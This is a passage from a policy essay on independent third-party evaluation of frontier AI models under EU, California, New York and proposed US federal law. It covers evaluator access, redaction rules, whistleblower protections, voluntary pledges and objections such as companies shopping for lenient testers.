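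After release, the company must give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, to its written reasoning, and to the version with the fewest safeguards, if there is one. The "similarly safe" exception applies too. The company can't retaliate against these evaluators, legally or technically, for their tests or findings as long as they behave responsibly. It can delay publication of their results for up to 30 business days, or longer in exceptional cases where publication would materially increase the danger.

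That is close to the safe harbour Longpre and colleagues asked for, but it covers only evaluators the company accepts. The company must, however, publish its criteria for accepting them.

The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so. The Act mentions access through programming interfaces and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), a draft rule published for comment would specify that this includes model weights, the computers that run the model, and every level of access the company gives its own employees. The institute argues that this would avoid long legal fights over what the Commission may inspect. If the Commission adopted this wording, its experts would have a legal right to roughly the access METR has at Anthropic by invitation.

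#### The state laws

SB 53 applies mainly to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train very large models. They must publish a framework explaining, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. With each new model, they must also report how far outside evaluators were involved, though a company that used none can meet this requirement by saying so.

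California's SB 53 lets a company redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. The company must still describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. METR had to negotiate a similar right to describe Anthropic's redactions. SB 53 also penalises materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so a company that exaggerates its outside testing could be breaking the law.

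New York largely copied this approach after Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes to the RAISE Act. The legislature first passed a version with penalties of up to $10 million, rising to $30 million for later violations, and Hochul's changes cut these by 90%. But New York gives companies 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California usually gives them 15 days. Neither state protects researchers who test models without a company's invitation.

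CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks. That consensus is mainly about disclosure, which helps people check whether a company keeps its commitments, but a company can easily meet them if it commits to very little.

### The federal proposals

None of the main federal proposals was law in early December 2026. The FRONTIER Act has the longest history of these. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. On 23 July they introduced its core as the FRONTIER Act, with four co-sponsors from both parties (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

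The July bill would have required large developers to undergo independent audits, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The Foundation for American Innovation noted that the bill also included a power to suspend a model's development or deployment. In return, it would have overridden new state laws on third-party auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure, so states could not have required stricter audits than Congress did.

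Trahan has since revised the bill. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares the new version with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and with the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that has one Republican backer. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

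The bills differ in how much control they would take away from the company. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Under the MONITOR Act, a company would need approval before releasing an advanced model, so the launch date would depend on the evaluation instead of the other way round. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

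These powers would change the incentives much more than the state laws do. A company may treat a $1 million fine as an ordinary business expense, but not a blocked launch. Liability would also make the company pay for more of the harm a flaw causes, giving it a stronger reason to keep testing.

Publication would matter less under such a law, as it does for bank examiners, but outsiders would still need a way to tell whether the regulator was doing its job. Congress could require evaluators to publish at least their main conclusions and allow redactions only for specific reasons like those in the Forum's letter.

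### What an NDA can't forbid

Whistleblower laws override some confidentiality agreements, but most American whistleblower laws protect employees better than outside testers. They also mainly protect reports to the authorities, not to newspapers.

| Law | Who can use it | What they can disclose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing critical safety risks | Catastrophic dangers or breaches of the Act, to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company |
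| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Current and former employees, and individual contractors who aren't themselves employers | Breaches of law or serious dangers to public health or safety, to a supervisor or public body |
| US Defend Trade Secrets Act | Any individual | Trade secrets, in confidence, to officials or a lawyer, to report a suspected breach of law |
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Any individual | Possible breaches of securities law, to the SEC |
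| EU Whistleblower Directive | Employees, contractors, suppliers' staff and others who learn of a breach through work | Breaches of covered EU law, now including the AI Act, to the company or authorities, and sometimes the public |

SB 53 forbids developers to use contracts to stop covered employees from reporting catastrophic risks or violations of the Act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who used it. An engineer who works on something other than safety may not count as covered, even if she is the first to notice a danger. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, so a rushed test or a biased model would not normally qualify unless the company had also broken the Act.

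Suppose a METR employee working inside an AI company in California discovers that a new model can help design a virus. The company's published framework requires it to delay release, but its leaders plan to launch anyway. SB 53's whistleblower section doesn't protect her, because she isn't the company's employee. She might still be able to warn officials. A large developer that ignores its own framework violates SB 53, and federal trade-secret law lets any individual report a suspected violation in confidence.

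That protection bars claims under trade-secret law but doesn't expressly bar a claim that she broke her NDA. It also covers only reports of a suspected breach of law. Without such a promise in the company's framework, the model could be just as dangerous, but she might have nothing illegal to report.

She would be safer in the EU. The directive covers people who work for a company's contractors and suppliers, and someone who properly reports a breach of the law isn't liable for breaking an NDA. If the authorities fail to act, or the danger to the public is imminent, she can sometimes go to the press. Employers can't remove these rights by contract. She would still need reasonable grounds to believe the company had broken a law, but the AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a reckless launch is more likely to be illegal there.

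Congress could close the American gap. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Grassley introduced in 2025, would extend protection to independent contractors. The Great American AI Act draft also included whistleblower protections, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). To cover METR's staff clearly, a law should name the employees of outside evaluators, since they don't work for the developer and usually aren't contractors themselves. Until then, evaluators could ask for every NDA to allow confidential reports to a regulator about serious danger.

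### Voluntary pledges

Companies have repeatedly promised outside testing without being legally required to. Those that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the 2024 summit in Seoul pledged to support external red-teaming and third-party evaluations, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*. The White House's AI accord of 2026 also relies on independent assessments. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls its treatment of them a "giant loophole" and asks who will audit the auditors. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments, so she would benefit from stricter accreditation, but the problem is real, because a company can choose an assessor that asks few questions if nobody decides who counts as independent.

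Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft were among them, but the United States, China, Google and Meta were not. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, the signatories promise shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

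The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body whose members include the leading developers, also uses the phrase "where appropriate" in saying that third-party assessments can confirm or supplement a company's own work. Some flexibility is reasonable, because a minor update doesn't need a month of outside testing. The EU Code allows for that too, but under conditions that a regulator can check. Without such conditions, the company decides both whether to use outside testing and whether that decision was reasonable.

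Pledges have advantages over laws. Companies can adopt them within weeks, and Anthropic's promise to embed evaluators led to a working arrangement in about a month. Journalists can also hold a company to a public promise. But critics can seldom prove that a company has broken a promise this vague.

### Objections to mandatory outside testing

Few people are available to do outside testing if a law requires it. Suppose that five companies each release six major models a year, and each model needs four evaluators for four weeks in each of four risk areas. That is 1,920 weeks of work a year, or about 43 full-time people working 45 weeks each. METR's whole staff is smaller, at about 35, but training 43 evaluators within a few years isn't impossible. Follow-up work and monitoring inside companies would require more people.

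Paying external evaluators and checking their competence may be the harder problem. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a central body to accredit and fund them. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on an EU AI Office workshop about the qualifications and independence that evaluators should have. Shared methods are still incomplete. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), which brings together institutes from nine countries and the EU, finished its first guidance in July but left out red-teaming.

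In its comments on a proposed federal framework, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) questions whether private assessors are the right choice. It argues that with only about five leading developers, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new private industry. But the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every release. Without them, a legal requirement for its approval would either delay safe models or become a formality.

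Wider access also creates security risks. A thief could steal the weights from an evaluator who has a copy, and the EU's draft rule would give the Commission's experts that kind of access. RUSI's *Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), a Google-supported study by a British defence institute, matches types of access to types of risk and calls for common access tiers. This seems better than one rule for everybody, since a researcher who tests whether a chatbot refuses dangerous requests, for example, doesn't need the weights.

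Mandatory testing could also become a formality, especially if the company chooses the tester. In an invented example, 20% of qualified evaluators are so lenient that they would pass a model with a serious flaw. If a company picks one at random, a flawed model has a 20% chance of passing. But if it quietly sounds out five evaluators and hires the most lenient, the chance rises to

1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup> = 67%

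Accreditation would help by removing some lenient evaluators. Having the regulator or a clearinghouse assign the evaluator would help more, because the company could no longer choose a lenient one. The EU Code doesn't provide for such assignment, and an evaluator can meet its independence requirement and still be lenient.

A weak test can be worse than none if customers and courts treat it as proof of safety. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly built assessment system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". Safeguards include keeping companies liable for harm even after a model passes and requiring evaluators to report what they couldn't test.

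Government evaluators with excellent access may still tell the public less than METR does. They may handle classified information about weapons or cyberattacks, and companies share more with evaluators they trust not to publish it. EU law requires the Commission to protect trade secrets. Companies send their detailed reports under the Code to the AI Office, and the public gets at most a summary.

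Government institutes can be open about their methods without revealing dangerous details. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators explain why they designed a test, which risks it examines and where its results apply. A law that lets officials block a model should also require them to publish the decision and the general reason for it. A company could then appeal, and the public could see whether the regulator ever blocks a model.
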